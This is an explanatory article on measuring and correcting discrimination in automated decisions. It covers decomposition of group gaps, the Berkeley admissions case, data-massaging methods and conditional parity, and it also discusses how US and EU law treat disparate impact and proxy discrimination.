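Σᵢ ½ [P(eᵢ|m) + P(eᵢ|f)] · [P(+|eᵢ,m) − P(+|eᵢ,f)],

an average of the gaps within programmes, weighted by how popular each programme is. Women are 10 points behind in both programmes, so the result has to be 10.

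The unexplained difference can be large even when women have the higher acceptance rate. If 80% of the men applied to medicine and 80% of the women applied to computer science at the same biased university, it would accept 31% of women and 29% of men. The total gap would be 2 points in women's favour, but the explained part would be 12 points in their favour, so the unexplained difference would still be 10 points against them. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

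### Averaged or pooled acceptance rates

One could also estimate P\* by dividing the total number of people accepted to a programme by the total number of applicants. This pooled rate is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. (The paper gives the second as 44%, but computer science accepted 70 women and 360 men, or 430 of 1,000 applicants.) With pooled rates, the explained part rises to 0.6 × (0.43 − 0.17), or 15.6 points, and only 6.4 points remain unexplained, although women's acceptance rate is 10 points lower than men's in both programmes.

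The missing 3.6 points come from the bias. Most applicants to medicine are women, whose scores the interviewers lowered, so medicine looks harder to enter than it is. Computer science looks easier for the same reason. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooling because it attributes part of the bias against women to the programme. If the university automated admissions at rates of 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, it would discriminate by programme instead of gender, which is a form of redlining.

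There is a good argument for pooling, though, when the number of places is fixed. If medicine has 170 places for 1,000 applicants and ignores gender, everyone's chance is 17%, not 20%. Men would then be 15.6 points ahead overall, and ending the bias would have narrowed the gap by exactly 6.4 points. Averaged rates suit decisions without a quota, such as loans, where the bank accepts everyone who qualifies. Žliobaitė and colleagues concede that a fixed number may be more reasonable for university admissions, which makes their university example an awkward fit for their formula. They leave the choice to whoever applies the method, but assume a fixed threshold in the rest of their work.

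Averaging also recovers the exact unbiased rate only because the test scores are spread evenly. Suppose instead that merit follows a bell curve, the unbiased threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and bias lowers it by half a standard deviation for men and raises it by the same amount for women. Then 15.9% of men and 2.3% of women get in. The average is 9.1%, but an unbiased process would accept 6.7%. The method also works only if men and women in the same programme are equally capable, since otherwise their rates would differ without any bias.

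### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Demographers had been using the same formula since 1955, when the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published it to measure how much of the difference between, say, two populations' death rates comes from differences in age. In economics, the better-known method is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973 to study pay. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) prove in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, for yes-or-no outcomes and characteristics that sort people into categories.

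Economists use regression for their version. They estimate how much pay changes with each characteristic, multiply each estimate by the difference between the groups' averages for that characteristic, and call the sum explained. In the earlier example, employers paid 10,000 euros more for a degree and 5,000 less to members of an ethnic minority. Average pay there is 38,000 in the majority and 27,000 in the minority. Degrees explain 6,000 of the 11,000 gap, and the other 5,000 is unexplained. A regression that leaves out ethnicity overvalues degrees, so it attributes 7,800 of the gap to them and leaves only 3,200 unexplained, which is the same error as pooling the acceptance rates.

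The split also depends on whose acceptance rates serve as the standard. At the biased university this makes no difference, because computer science is 20 points easier to enter than medicine for both sexes. Suppose instead that it accepted 55% of its male applicants, which would raise the total gap to 30 points. Programme choice would then explain 18 points at the men's rates, 12 at the women's and 15 at the average of the two. A second version of Kitagawa's method reports the ambiguous part separately. Here it attributes 12 points to programme choice, 12 to unequal rates and 6 to the interaction between them. Using the average rates divides those 6 points equally between programme choice and unequal rates.

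Kitagawa's formula uses only the two groups' rates and shares, so an auditor can apply it to published totals without seeing individual records. Oaxaca and Sierminska mention this as an advantage where confidentiality matters.

Oaxaca interpreted the unexplained part of the pay gap as the effect of discrimination, which is reasonable only if the regression includes every legitimate influence on pay. If experience affects pay, differs between the groups and is missing from the data, its effect ends up in the unexplained part. The admissions formula has the same limitation, since a difference in test scores between the groups within a programme would look like bias.

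### Admissions at Berkeley

A well-known real case has the same pattern as the unbiased university. For autumn 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that 277 fewer women got in than would have if both sexes had had the same chance. But when they looked for the departments responsible, they found only four out of 85 with a statistically significant bias against women, and the combined shortfall in those four was 26 women. Another six had a significant bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

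The explanation was that departments differed greatly in how hard they were to enter, and women tended to apply to the harder ones. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted both sexes at the same rate, and added up the results. The departments actually admitted 60 more women than that total. A difference that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

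They used each department's pooled acceptance rate for this, a choice Žliobaitė and colleagues later rejected. Pooling cannot reverse the direction of a department's bias, but it makes the bias look smaller. If w women and m men apply to a department, the calculated surplus of women is the difference between women's and men's acceptance rates multiplied by wm/(w + m), a factor that is always smaller than w.

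The six largest departments show the pattern clearly. For each sex, the table gives the share of applicants to these departments who chose each one, and the share of its applicants that each department admitted. The table is based on figures in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, which takes them from a statistics textbook.

| Department | Women who chose it | Men who chose it | Women admitted | Men admitted |
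|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 31% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 1% | 21% | 68% | 63% |
| C | 32% | 12% | 34% | 37% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 35% | 33% |
| E | 21% | 7% | 24% | 28% |
| F | 19% | 14% | 7% | 6% |

Together, these departments admitted men at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than women. By the formula with averaged rates, choice of department explains about 17.7 points, more than the whole gap. The unexplained difference is therefore about 3.5 points in women's favour, nearly all of it from department A. The University of Pennsylvania uses another method, which weights each department by its total number of applicants of both sexes and gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

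Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude from this case that there was no discrimination. Bickel and colleagues were more careful, clearing the admissions process as a whole but not every decision in it, and they had to assume that male and female applicants to the same department were equally qualified. They also thought that the bias might lie earlier in the educational system. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which fewer women had studied, and in their view women's schooling and upbringing had "shunted" them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Whether such a difference can count as explained depends partly on its causes, which the formula cannot identify.

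### What a corrected model has to do

Žliobaitė and colleagues require a model trained on biased records to accept men and women in the same stratum at the same rate, and they require that rate to be P\*. The first requirement is a version of the similar-treatment condition, and the second gives e\* a definite value.

A model trained without the gender column can meet the first requirement and fail the second. At the biased university, it would learn the pooled rates of 17% and 43% and put men 15.6 points ahead, instead of the 12 points that programme choice explains. An auditor could easily miss this by recalculating P\* from the model's own predictions. Those predictions are the same for both sexes within each programme, so the formula would count all 15.6 points as explained. To detect the problem, the auditor has to use the P\* estimated from the historical decisions.

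In one simulation with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, both programmes had the same standards, and only the interviewers' bias caused different outcomes for men and women. A decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of simple questions, was trained on these records without gender. It still favoured the programme with more men, and this effect grew as men's and women's choices of programme diverged. The effect disappeared when men and women chose each programme equally often.

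### Local massaging

Žliobaitė and colleagues correct the training data before training a model on it. Their first method, local massaging, changes recorded decisions in four steps.

1. Divide the records into strata, here one for each programme.
2. In each stratum, average the men's and women's acceptance rates to get P\*. For each sex, multiply the number of applicants by the difference between their actual rate and P\*. The result is the number of decisions to change.
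3. Train a model within the stratum to estimate each person's chance of acceptance, and use it to rank the men and the women separately.
4. Change that number of accepted men to rejected, starting with those closest to the threshold. Do the reverse for women who just missed acceptance.

In medicine, the women's rate is 5 points below P\* and the men's is 5 points above it. The method therefore changes 40 of the 680 rejected women to accepted and 10 of the 50 accepted men to rejected. In computer science, it changes the records of 10 women and 40 men. After these 100 changes to the 2,000 records, the data match the unbiased university exactly.

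If the ranking follows the test scores, the method also picks the people whose results the interviewers' bias had changed. They are the women with scores from 81 to 85, who just missed a place in medicine, and the men with scores from 76 to 80, who barely got in. Ranking the sexes separately helps because adding the same amount to every man's score does not change the men's order. With real records, nobody knows whose results the bias changed, and the method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the ranking and of the assumption that the bias is fixed.

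### Local preferential sampling

The second method changes how often records appear in the data without altering the decisions they contain. In each stratum, it deletes the records of some accepted men near the threshold and duplicates those of some rejected men near it. It does the opposite for women, deleting records of rejected applicants and duplicating those of accepted ones. The new training data therefore contain fewer examples of the biased decisions and more of the opposite kind.

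To bring the men's acceptance rate in medicine from 25% to 20%, the method has to delete 10 accepted men and duplicate 10 rejected ones, which leaves 40 accepted men out of 200. The published instructions halve both numbers, which would leave 45 accepted men, or 22.5%, and close only half of the gap between men and women. This is probably a slip, since according to the accompanying text the resampled data should reach P\*.

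### Results on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both methods on two datasets, with gender as the protected characteristic. The first was Adult, a standard collection of American census data used to predict who has a high income. They used 15,696 of its records, in which about 11% of the women and 30% of the men had a high income. (The paper's table labels these figures as thousands of dollars, apparently by mistake.) The women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and the men 42.4. The second dataset had 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, and the task was to predict who had a high-income profession. The researchers treated each of the other characteristics in turn as explanatory.

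Removing gender before training left much of the unexplained difference in place, especially in the Adult data. Two older methods, which equalise the overall rates, removed the total gap in the Adult data but reversed the discrimination. This reversal was largest when marital status was the explanatory characteristic, and smaller with working hours or age. In the Dutch data, the older methods overcorrected when education was the explanatory characteristic.

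The university example shows why this happens. To accept 30% of each sex overall, the university could accept 26% of women and 14% of men in medicine, and 46% of women and 34% of men in computer science. Women would then be 12 points ahead in each programme, after having been 10 points behind. In general, reducing the total gap to zero creates an unexplained difference as large as the explained one, in the opposite direction.

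The local methods brought the unexplained difference in the Adult data close to zero for every explanatory characteristic, except when massaging was used with family relationship, whose values include "wife" and "husband". The methods did less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlation between gender and the other characteristics in that data, because they designed the methods for strong correlations. When the correlation is weak, deleting the gender column should already work reasonably well.

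Accuracy fell by at most 5%, but this figure probably exaggerates the loss because the experimenters measured accuracy against the original records, which included the discrimination. At the university, a model that reproduced every unbiased decision would disagree with 100 of the 2,000 biased records and so appear only 95% accurate.

### Several explanatory characteristics at once

Employers may have good reason to pay for both experience and working hours. An analysis can account for both by using a separate stratum for each combination, such as long hours with no experience, but this works poorly with many characteristics. Ten characteristics with four values each have more than a million combinations, and the Adult sample has fewer than 16,000 people. Most people would be alone in their stratum, with nobody of the other sex to compare them with, so the unexplained difference would disappear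 only because there was too little data to detect it. Räz's objection about data that distinguish everyone applies here too.

Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore grouped people with k-means clustering, which divides records into a chosen number of groups with similar values. They left out gender, income and three characteristics closely tied to gender (relationship, marital status and occupation) so that the clusters would not just separate men from women. With between 5 and 16 clusters, the local methods removed almost exactly the unexplained difference, while the older methods again removed too much. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), the longer version of their work, reports similar success on synthetic and real data with one or more explanatory characteristics.

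If a cluster contains people who work 35 hours and people who work 45, and most of those working 35 are women, some of the pay gap within it comes from working hours, but the formula will count that part as unexplained. Using more, smaller clusters reduces this error but leaves fewer people to compare in each one.

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) used propensity scores instead. A propensity score is a person's probability of belonging to the protected group, given their other characteristics. As Žliobaitė describes the method, the researchers estimated the scores with a logistic regression, divided the scores into five strata, and compared men and women within each stratum. They did not combine the five results, but Žliobaitė notes that one could do so with the formula for the unexplained difference.

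A single score, the probability that an applicant is a woman, can replace a long list of characteristics when grouping applicants. Suppose that the university also has a law school with 400 female and 100 male applicants. Women make up 80% of the applicants to both law and medicine, so all these applicants have a score of 0.8 and belong to the same stratum, even if law is much easier to enter. This does no harm, because two-thirds of both the women and the men in the stratum applied to medicine, so neither sex has an advantage from its choice of programme.

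The ranges still have to be narrow, since a range from 0.6 to 0.8 can combine programmes with quite different shares of women. Using the score also means treating every variable in the regression as a legitimate explanation. If the redlining bank's auditor includes the address, white and non-white applicants from the same district will have similar scores, and the auditor will find no discrimination.

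### Gaps that cancel out

A single total for the unexplained difference can also hide large differences in opposite directions. *FairMod* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes. Women's rate is 22 points higher than men's in the public sector and 24 points lower in the private sector, but the formula with averaged rates gives an unexplained difference of about half a point.

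Bickel and colleagues had warned that opposite biases can cancel out, using two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". If one admits 50 fewer women than expected and the other admits 50 more, the university as a whole looks perfectly fair. They still thought an overall measure was reasonable if somebody wanted one, but saw no easy answer to whether a university should be judged by its total or by its worst departments.

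Liu and colleagues average the gaps within strata, weighted by the number of people in each, and also check whether the gap in any stratum exceeds a maximum. To correct a model, they change some of its predictions until every stratum is within the limit for all protected characteristics at once. Handling the characteristics one at a time may not work, because a change that narrows the gap between men and women can widen the gap between racial groups.

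### Conditional parity

The strictest response to cancellation is to allow no gap in any stratum. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, call this conditional parity. Let x be a decision or score, a the protected characteristic and z the characteristics on which the decision-maker may base a distinction. Conditional parity requires

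L(x | a, z) = L(x | a′, z) for every z and every two groups a and a′,

where L is the whole distribution of x and not just its average. An employee who compares her pay only with that of men in the same position is implicitly using this standard, with position as z. She accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more.

Several other criteria are special cases of conditional parity. It becomes statistical parity if z is empty, and equalised odds if z is the actual outcome, such as whether someone repaid a loan. If z is the department, it is the standard that Bickel and colleagues applied at Berkeley.

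Ritov and colleagues use cannabis charges to show what can go wrong when z is empty. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, an African American adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as an Anglo American adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. That ratio alone does not show whether the police targeted African Americans, because rates of cannabis use might differ. To find out, one would have to compare people with similar use.

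Neither conditional parity nor statistical parity implies the other. The unbiased university satisfies only conditional parity, while the sectors in *FairMod* satisfy only statistical parity.

Conditional parity covers the whole distribution, so it still holds after later processing. If men and women in a stratum have the same distribution of scores, they are equally likely to pass any cut-off. By contrast, applying a cut-off to the scores can break the Lipschitz condition.

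But conditional parity restricts only differences within strata, so it does not replace P\*. The university could lower its acceptance rate in medicine to 5% for both sexes and keep computer science at 40%. It would then accept 12% of women and 33% of men without violating conditional parity. That is a difference of 21 points, whereas programme choice explained only 12 points at the original unbiased rates.

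Ritov and colleagues also point out that conditional parity is vacuous if z includes a proxy for the protected characteristic. American insurers have long charged drivers more in mostly minority neighbourhoods, citing a higher risk of accidents. A price that depends only on the postcode always satisfies parity conditional on the postcode. The redlining bank likewise satisfies parity conditional on the address, but it fails parity conditional on income if incomes are the same in both districts.

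## Which characteristics may justify a group difference

The choice of explanatory characteristic largely determines whether the redlining bank passes. Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate this choice with two possible explanations for a pay gap between women and men. They think working hours may be an appropriate reason for different monthly salaries, but being a "wife" or a "husband" may not be, because the words are so close in meaning to "woman" and "man". Statistics cannot separate the two cases, because their method requires only that an explanatory characteristic correlate with gender and carry some information about pay, and family relationship does both.

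They see no objective truth about which explanation is more reasonable, and leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) also starts from a list drawn up by others, with education as a permitted explanation and marital status as a forbidden one.

That is a reasonable division of labour, but lawmakers and experts then need a standard for deciding which characteristics may justify a group difference. They could accept any characteristic that predicts the outcome, only those that cause it, only those that people control, or only those that a legitimate aim requires.

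### Adding incomes to the redlining bank

The redlining bank is a test case for all four standards. As before, it approves 60% of applicants from the north of the town and 20% from the south, choosing at random within each district. Suppose every applicant has either a high or a low income, and 90% of high earners and 50% of low earners would repay a loan. Among applicants with the same income, repayment does not depend on race or address.

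| | White, north | Non-white, north | White, south | Non-white, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 45 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| Low income | 45 | 5 | 14 | 56 |

Under the decomposition formula with averaged rates, address explains the bank's entire 28-percentage-point racial gap. Income explains only 0.6 points, because the bank never considered it.

### Anything that predicts repayment

The address predicts repayment. In the north, 70% of applicants would repay, compared with 62% in the south, because more people in the north have high incomes. If predictive power is enough to justify a group difference, the bank has justified the entire gap.

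Lenders can defend this standard by arguing that they lose money when they turn away good customers. One industry commenter told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator of consumer lending, that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

But accepting predictive power as an adequate justification would practically abolish the ban on indirect discrimination. A rule counts as indirect discrimination only if it is unjustified, and under this standard every useful proxy would be justified. The ban would cover only useless rules, which a lender that wants to make money has no reason to keep. A learning algorithm generally relies on a characteristic because that characteristic improved predictions on the training data, so almost every characteristic a trained model uses would be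 justified. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, add that if the outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

Race itself would also meet this standard, since in the example 69% of white and 63% of non-white applicants would repay. Only a separate ban on direct discrimination stops the bank from using race, so even defenders of the standard have to accept that some accurate predictors are not good reasons.

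The outcome may also be the wrong thing to predict. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a British medical school that automated its admissions in the 1980s. An employee wrote a program to imitate the selectors' past decisions and gave negative weights to being female and non-Caucasian. Both weights made the imitation more accurate. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

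A stricter version accepts a characteristic only if it still improves predictions after the bank has accounted for every better-justified characteristic. This would exclude the address here, since it doesn't improve predictions once the bank accounts for income. However, the result depends on what data the bank collects, so a bank that never asks about income could keep using the address.

### Causes of repayment

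Under a causal standard, income can justify a group difference in lending because people repay loans out of it, but an address cannot. Whether an address is relevant can depend on the type of loan. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that a postcode also carries information about property prices, which are relevant to some lending decisions. If a mortgage customer defaults, the amount the bank recovers depends on the value of the house.

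If applied strictly, a rule that a characteristic must cause the outcome would exclude too much. A payment missed three years ago is evidence of habits or circumstances that might cause a default next year, though it does not cause the default itself. Few people would forbid a lender to consider it. But if evidence of a cause is good enough, a lender could also use an applicant's address as evidence of income. A regulator would have to decide how direct the evidence must be, and whether the lender could have measured the cause itself. Researchers who use causal models face the same decision when they label some characteristics as "resolving variables".

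### What the applicant controls

Many people think it is fairer to hold applicants responsible for their choices than for their luck. On this view, a default caused by reckless spending may count against someone, but one caused by a hospital bill should not. Ana's short credit history should not count against her either, since it results from immigrating two years ago. An applicant's address is a borderline case, because people choose where to live, but only among places that they can afford and that have landlords who will accept them.

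But luck affects repayment as much as choice does. Someone who has lost half their income through illness may be unable to repay a loan, and a lender who ignores this does not help the borrower.

People's control over a characteristic is not sufficient to justify a group difference either. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an online shop that charges users of a particular web browser more because it finds that they are less attentive to prices. Anyone can change browser, but that hardly makes the higher price fair. People can also change their religion, yet most anti-discrimination laws protect it. Control may be one reason to treat a characteristic more or less strictly, but it is a poor test of whether that characteristic can justify a group difference.

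### What the lender needs

Under the last standard, a characteristic may justify a group difference if the bank needs it to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making loans that people repay. Comparing the bank's rule with alternatives shows whether the bank needs the characteristic.

| Rule | Loans | Expected defaults | White applicants approved | Non-white applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
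| Present rule, by address | 80 | 26 | 53% | 24% |
| Approve every high earner | 80 | 8 | 46% | 32% |

Approving every high earner gives the bank the same number of loans, far fewer defaults and half the racial gap. The bank therefore does not need the address. A gap of 14 points remains, and income justifies it unless someone finds another rule that works as well with a smaller gap. (Whether past injustice made those incomes unequal is a separate problem, about base rates.)

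Whether a characteristic justifies a group difference depends on the task as well as the characteristic. Žliobaitė and colleagues mention a large consultancy that rejected job applicants with criminal records, which were correlated with race in the data. By their account, the court did not object to using criminal records in general, but found that a conviction was not relevant to this screening.

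This is the most defensible of the four standards. Under it, some rules still count as indirect discrimination, and lenders can use relevant information, even about things nobody controls. Applying it requires judgement, however. If a third rule would produce 10 defaults and a gap of 8 points, somebody would have to decide whether narrowing the gap by 6 points justifies two more defaults.

### Included-variable bias

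A characteristic that is relevant in principle can still be a bad explanation if discrimination has affected its recorded values. Suppose a lender's staff interview 100 men and 100 women and rate each person's reliability. The men and women are equally reliable, but the staff are prejudiced and give a high rating to 60 men and only 40 women. The lender then approves 80% of people with a high rating and 30% of people with a low one, regardless of sex.

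The lender approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women, and this 10-point gap comes entirely from prejudice. But men and women with the same rating have the same chance of approval, so an auditor who treats the rating as explanatory will attribute the whole gap to it. This error is called included-variable bias, a term that the legal scholar Ian Ayres used in a 2005 paper on organ transplants. It is the counterpart of the better-known omitted-variable bias, in which an analyst leaves out a legitimate factor and mistakes its effect for discrimination.

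Leaving out the rating solves the problem only if the rating is worthless. Suppose instead that fair interviewers would have given a high rating to 55 men and 45 women, which would have put men 5 points ahead. The correct estimate of discrimination is then 5 points, whereas an analysis that includes the rating finds none and an analysis without it finds 10. An auditor can report both figures, but a more accurate estimate requires investigating how the staff produced the ratings.

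The rules attached to a characteristic can also be biased. At the unbiased university, medicine accepted 20% of applicants and computer science 40%, which put men 12 points ahead. Suppose medicine had also accepted 40% until the university halved the rate because medicine had become popular with women. The decomposition would still count all 12 points as explained. Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the discrimination in the historical data was direct, with no redlining, and their method is valid only under that assumption. This is a strong assumption for lending data, given the history of redlining.

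Real disparities that remain after an adjustment are also hard to interpret. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that American mortgage lenders rejected applicants of colour more often than white applicants in 2023, even after allowing for credit score, income and loan size. The adjusted gap understates the problem if past discrimination lowered those scores and incomes, but it may overstate the problem if the analysis left out a legitimate factor, such as savings.

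### Business necessity in American law

American disparate-impact law uses a version of the necessity standard that goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade such requirements even without a discriminatory motive.

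Congress wrote the test into the Act in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular employment practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by identifying an alternative practice that serves the employer's needs with less disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt.

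Until 2026, lending had a similar test under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's official commentary allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disproportionate effect. The redlining bank would fail this test because approving high earners works better and has a less disproportionate effect. The rule with 10 defaults might not count as an alternative, however, because it arguably does not work *as well* as the one with 8.

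### The retreat from disparate impact since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, but it can change the regulations federal agencies write and the cases they bring.

The CFPB followed with a final rule on 22 April 2026. The law firm Venable calls it the most significant change to Regulation B since the regulation's implementation (*CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*, but under the new text, the Act does not provide for that test. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people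 on that basis. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

Under this rule, the redlining bank breaks federal credit law if it chose to use addresses to exclude non-white applicants, but not if it did so to predict repayment. This rule is even more permissive than one that accepts any predictive characteristic, because the bank does not have to show that an address predicts anything.

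The CFPB mainly argues that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, does not refer to the consequences of actions. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to consequences and such a reading fits its purpose. Opponents disagree about the Act's text and also cite a 1976 Senate report, from when Congress extended the Act to race. According to that report, courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", with *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replies that the report cannot make up for missing words in the statute. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit.

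The CFPB also fears that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies. This concern has a basis, because anyone looking for a less discriminatory alternative must compare outcomes by group. But comparing two lending rules by their effects on groups differs from giving an applicant a different answer because of race. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

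Other agencies made similar changes in 2026:

- In June, the Transportation Department said that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
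- By August, the Federal Trade Commission had ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported.

None of this removes the employment test from the Civil Rights Act or overturns *Inclusive Communities*, which interpreted the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims against mortgage lenders, though they cannot bring them against credit card companies under the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

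State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment. The CFPB rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

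### Legitimate aim and proportionality in EU law

The EU's race directive allows a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group only if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". For the redlining bank, avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim. Selecting by address is arguably appropriate because it reduces defaults a little, but it is not necessary because selecting by income reduces them more and does less harm to non-white applicants.

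The outcome is harder to predict when the alternatives are less clear. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe. A driver could reply that staff should check failed matches by hand. A court would then have to weigh the cost of those checks against the harm to drivers who wrongly lose work.

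The protection also depends on the characteristic and the field. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes the main EU directives. Those on race and gender cover goods and services, whereas the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. The paper also quotes a draft rule against discrimination in consumer credit on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes all of these characteristics. The EU adopted that rule in 2023, in a new Consumer Credit Directive due to apply from 20 November 2026. The rule still allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them. *Fair Enough?* lists objective justification among the questions that society has yet to settle.

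### Conditional demographic disparity

European courts have no fixed numerical threshold for when a disadvantage needs justifying. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call the courts' approach "contextual equality". Judges consider the type of harm, whether it affects a minority and whether it reflects a systemic injustice, and they decide case by case which groups to compare. Wachter and colleagues value this flexibility and think developers cannot build it into software. But they worry that, without common evidence, developers will pick whichever fairness measure makes their system look best.

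They therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard starting point. Demographic disparity is a group's share of the rejected applicants minus its share of the accepted ones. The conditional version calculates this difference within each stratum, such as an income band. An analyst can then average the results, weighting each stratum by its number of applicants.

For the redlining bank, the expected figures are as follows.

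| Applicants | Non-white share of rejected | Non-white share of accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.7% | 27.5% | 29.2 points |
| North | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| South | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| High income | 48.2% | 21.7% | 26.5 points |
| Low income | 61.6% | 32.3% | 29.3 points |

The average disparity is 28.2 points conditional on income and zero conditional on the address. A court therefore cannot use the measure to choose between these conditions. Wachter and colleagues want only to standardise the evidence and leave its interpretation to judges. A court that saw both results would still learn that the bank's defence depends entirely on the address.

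The measure depends on the size of the group, which is a drawback. Suppose a lender approves half of 980 majority applicants but only 2 of 20 minority applicants. The approval rates are 50% and 10%, yet the minority makes up 3.5% of rejected applicants and 0.4% of accepted applicants, a disparity of only 3.1 percentage points. A court that relied on this number alone could easily overlook severe discrimination against a small minority, so it should also see the approval rates.

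### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

All these arguments about justification concern indirect discrimination. In EU law, a lender generally cannot justify direct discrimination, because only the directives' definition of indirect discrimination includes an exception for justified rules. The ban on direct discrimination has narrow exceptions, such as genuine job requirements, and a broader one for age in employment.

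The standard is this strict because people have a claim to be judged as individuals, even when a statistic about their group is accurate. The US Supreme Court explained this in *Manhart*, a case about an employer that charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. McHugh (2020), in *Discrimination Law*, quotes the Court's statement that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone to whom it does not apply.

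Whether the use of a proxy can be justified therefore depends largely on whether it is direct or indirect discrimination. In *Dekker*, a Dutch case from 1990, an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman because it expected to bear the cost of her leave. The European Court of Justice regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, so the refusal was direct discrimination and the employer could not use the cost as a defence. This finding did not require hostility towards women. American law is narrower, because disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic.

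Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for applying this idea to algorithms. Proxy capacity is how much a characteristic reveals about the protected one, and proxy use is how much the model relies on that characteristic in its predictions. Both have to be present. A photograph may reveal skin colour, but a model that processes photographs does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

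The redlining bank uses the address, since moving from north to south cuts an applicant's chance of a loan from 60% to 20%. The address also has considerable capacity, since guessing that every northern applicant is white and every southern one non-white would be right for 170 of the 200 applicants, or 85%. But people of both races live in both districts, so address is less closely tied to race than pregnancy is to sex.

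An average of this kind can mislead. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and four of the women are pregnant. Guessing that the pregnant applicants are women and the rest are men would be right only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Yet a ban on pregnant applicants would exclude only women. To detect a case like *Dekker*, an auditor has to look at the people the rule disadvantages, not at how well the characteristic predicts group membership across all applicants.

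Using a looser proxy can also be direct discrimination, depending on the lender's reasons. In *CHEZ*, a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had mounted its meters about six metres up, out of reach, in a district where most residents were Roma. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. A bank that avoids a district because of its residents' ethnic origin could likewise be liable, even though some of the people it turns away are white.

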